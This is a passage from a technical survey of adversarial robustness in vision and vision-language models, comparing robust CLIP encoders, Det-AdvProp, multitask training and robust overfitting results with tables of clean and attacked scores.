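| Encoder | Adversarial training of the encoder | Captions, clean / attacked | Questions, clean / attacked |
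|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0.0% |
| FARE | ImageNet, tied to CLIP's embeddings | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | web pictures with text, then ImageNet labels | 82.9 / 32.9 | 44.6% / 21.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web pictures with text | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

An encoder can therefore pass on much of its robustness to a system whose other parts were trained only on clean pictures. Malik and colleagues credit training on pictures paired with text, and argue that scale alone isn't enough. ViT-B/16 is a poor test of that claim because it is smaller than the AdvXL encoders and was trained on far less data. A closer comparison is between AdvXL-H and a version without the final training on ImageNet labels. That version averaged 44.2 on captioning under attack, 11 points more than AdvXL-H,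 so specialising in ImageNet's classes seems to make an encoder less useful for describing pictures.

Adversarial training of the layers above the encoder helped a little when the encoder was AdvXLCLIP-L. It raised the attacked scores to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for questions, but lowered the clean scores to 92.1 and 49.4%. With the original CLIP, it lowered the clean caption score to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of such a model requires a robust encoder. However, their usual procedure keeps the encoder frozen, so if they followed it here, the training could not have made the encoder, the weakest part, more robust. Updating AdvXLCLIP-L during this stage reduced the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1.

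Other recent work tries to improve the encoder itself. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides CLIP's adversarial training with better text than TeCoA's class names and reports more robust classification of unfamiliar classes. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) adds an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP as a second branch beside another encoder and reports a large gain in robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. This defense is designed for attackers who don't know what task the encoder will be used for. An attacker who can compute gradients through the finished system could attack it more precisely.

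### Can adversarial examples raise clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but some researchers use adversarial examples as data augmentation to try to raise it. Det-AdvProp, from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), does this for object detectors. Like MTD, it makes one adversarial image from the class loss and one from the box loss, and keeps the one that harms the detector's performance more. It then trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation statistics for each.

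A normalisation layer subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 on clean pictures and 4 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an even mix of the two, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so a typical clean value of 2 becomes −0.71 instead of 0. Keeping separate statistics for clean and altered pictures avoids this shift, and the finished detector uses only the clean statistics.

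Det-AdvProp reported gains on both clean and corrupted COCO images. These gains do not show robustness to attacks, and segmentation networks trained on half-clean batches had no robustness to strong attacks. The method also depends on its adjustments. Yamada and Otani cite it when warning that applying robustness techniques unchanged during fine-tuning can lower accuracy.

A model's clean score can improve after adversarial training for reasons other than the adversarial training itself. TeCoA at a budget of 2/255 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but it also trained on ImageNet's labels, which CLIP had never used. Average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. FARE, which used the same images without labels, scored 74.2% on ImageNet. One adversarially trained speech recogniser also had a better clean word error rate, but this is similarly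 hard to interpret because its design had changed too.

### Does learning several tasks make a network harder to attack?

A network for driving scenes can both label every pixel and estimate distances, using one backbone and a separate head for each task. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) argued that such a network is harder to attack because the gradients of different tasks partly cancel.

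Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss of M tasks, and r_c is the gradient of task c with respect to the picture. For a very small change, the possible damage is proportional to the length of the average gradient. If the gradients have the same typical length, a mean of zero and the same correlation ρ between any two tasks, the theorem of Mao and colleagues simplifies to

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c\Big\| \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

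Four unrelated tasks halve the damage. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, four of them reduce it only to 79% of its original level, and no number of tasks could bring it below 71%. If the tasks are effectively the same, adding more doesn't reduce the damage.

The argument only covers an attacker who wants to harm all tasks together. Someone who just wants to hide a pedestrian can follow the gradient of that one task, and nothing in the formula makes that gradient smaller. Mao and colleagues therefore tested attacks on a single task experimentally. They trained 110 networks on pairs of tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, and attacked the main task with 50 steps of PGD at 4/255. Of these networks, 90 did better than one trained on the main task alone, and the average gain over all 110 was 10%. Segmentation started at only 13.4 mIoU under attack, so its average relative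 gain of 14% is about two points.

On Cityscapes, they also combined the idea with adversarial training. The second task was reconstructing the picture in the first comparison and estimating depth in the second. Houdini is an attack aimed at mIoU, here with 100 steps at 4/255:

| Training of the same segmentation network | Clean mIoU | mIoU under Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, segmentation only | 48.6 | 5.0 |
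| Normal, with reconstruction | 49.6 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial, segmentation only | 42.0 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial, with depth | 43.3 | 19.5 |

The second task improved robustness in both cases without lowering clean accuracy, but adversarial training added ten times as much robustness. The last two rows also differ in their training attacks, because the two-task network trained on images perturbed to attack both tasks. The second task's gain of one or two points is small enough that a better attack could change the comparison. On the normally trained networks, PGD was still getting stronger between 10 and 100 steps.

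Mao and colleagues proposed that segmentation is inherently more robust than classification because each pixel counts as a task. Later tests contradict any strong version of this claim. When Croce and colleagues attacked a normally trained segmentation network, its pixel accuracy fell from 93.4% to 31.1% at a budget of 0.5/255 and to 4.9% at 1/255. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so hundreds of thousands of them give far less protection than the same number of independent tasks would.

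### Better losses, overfitting remedies and extra data

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from changes to the training recipe, including TRADES, early stopping, generated images and adversarial weight perturbation. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's weights slightly in a harmful direction before each update, so that training settles where such shifts matter less. Croce and colleagues suggest that other losses, unlabelled and synthetic data, and weight perturbation might help with segmentation. Of these, they tested only their own attack losses, which brought no gain in training.

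Their results do give a hint about robust overfitting. On ADE20K, they trained two designs from robust backbones for 32 and for 128 epochs:

| Network on ADE20K | Epochs | Pixel accuracy, 8/255 | mIoU, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 32 | 30.6% | 13.7 |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 128 | 26.4% | 17.2 |
| Segmenter with ViT-S | 32 | 34.2% | 14.2 |
| Segmenter with ViT-S | 128 | 33.3% | 14.9 |

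Longer training lowered pixel accuracy at the larger budget, as robust overfitting would, but it raised mIoU at the budget used in training. These results come from separate runs, each with its own schedule, so they don't show whether early stopping helps. Testing that would require measuring a single run's robustness on held-out images as it trains. The robustness of Li and colleagues' object detectors levelled off with longer training instead of declining, and ARMOR's claim about robust overfitting concerns a different problem.

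The most relevant controlled comparison of losses is in speaker recognition. Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation, whose penalty resembles that of TRADES, failed against PGD there. This isn't evidence against TRADES, which uses a strong attack to find the changes it penalises. The hybrid loss of Pal and colleagues did slightly better than PGD training, but choosing from a fixed list of speakers is still a classification task. In LiDAR detection, BAFT adjusts the balance between clean and altered scans, much as β does in TRADES. Where the attack worked properly, BAFT scored slightly better on clean scans but was a little less robust.

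Of these refinements, extra data is the hardest to isolate. A detector built on a robust ImageNet backbone gains from pretraining on more than a million additional images, but it also starts with weights that are already robust, and the detection experiments don't separate the two effects. In malware detection, Dyrmishi et al. and Bostani et al. disagreed about the value of more adversarial examples, but both added only altered versions of programs they already had. The large gains on CIFAR-10 came from new images, so the equivalent test for malware would add new programs and keep the training attack the same.
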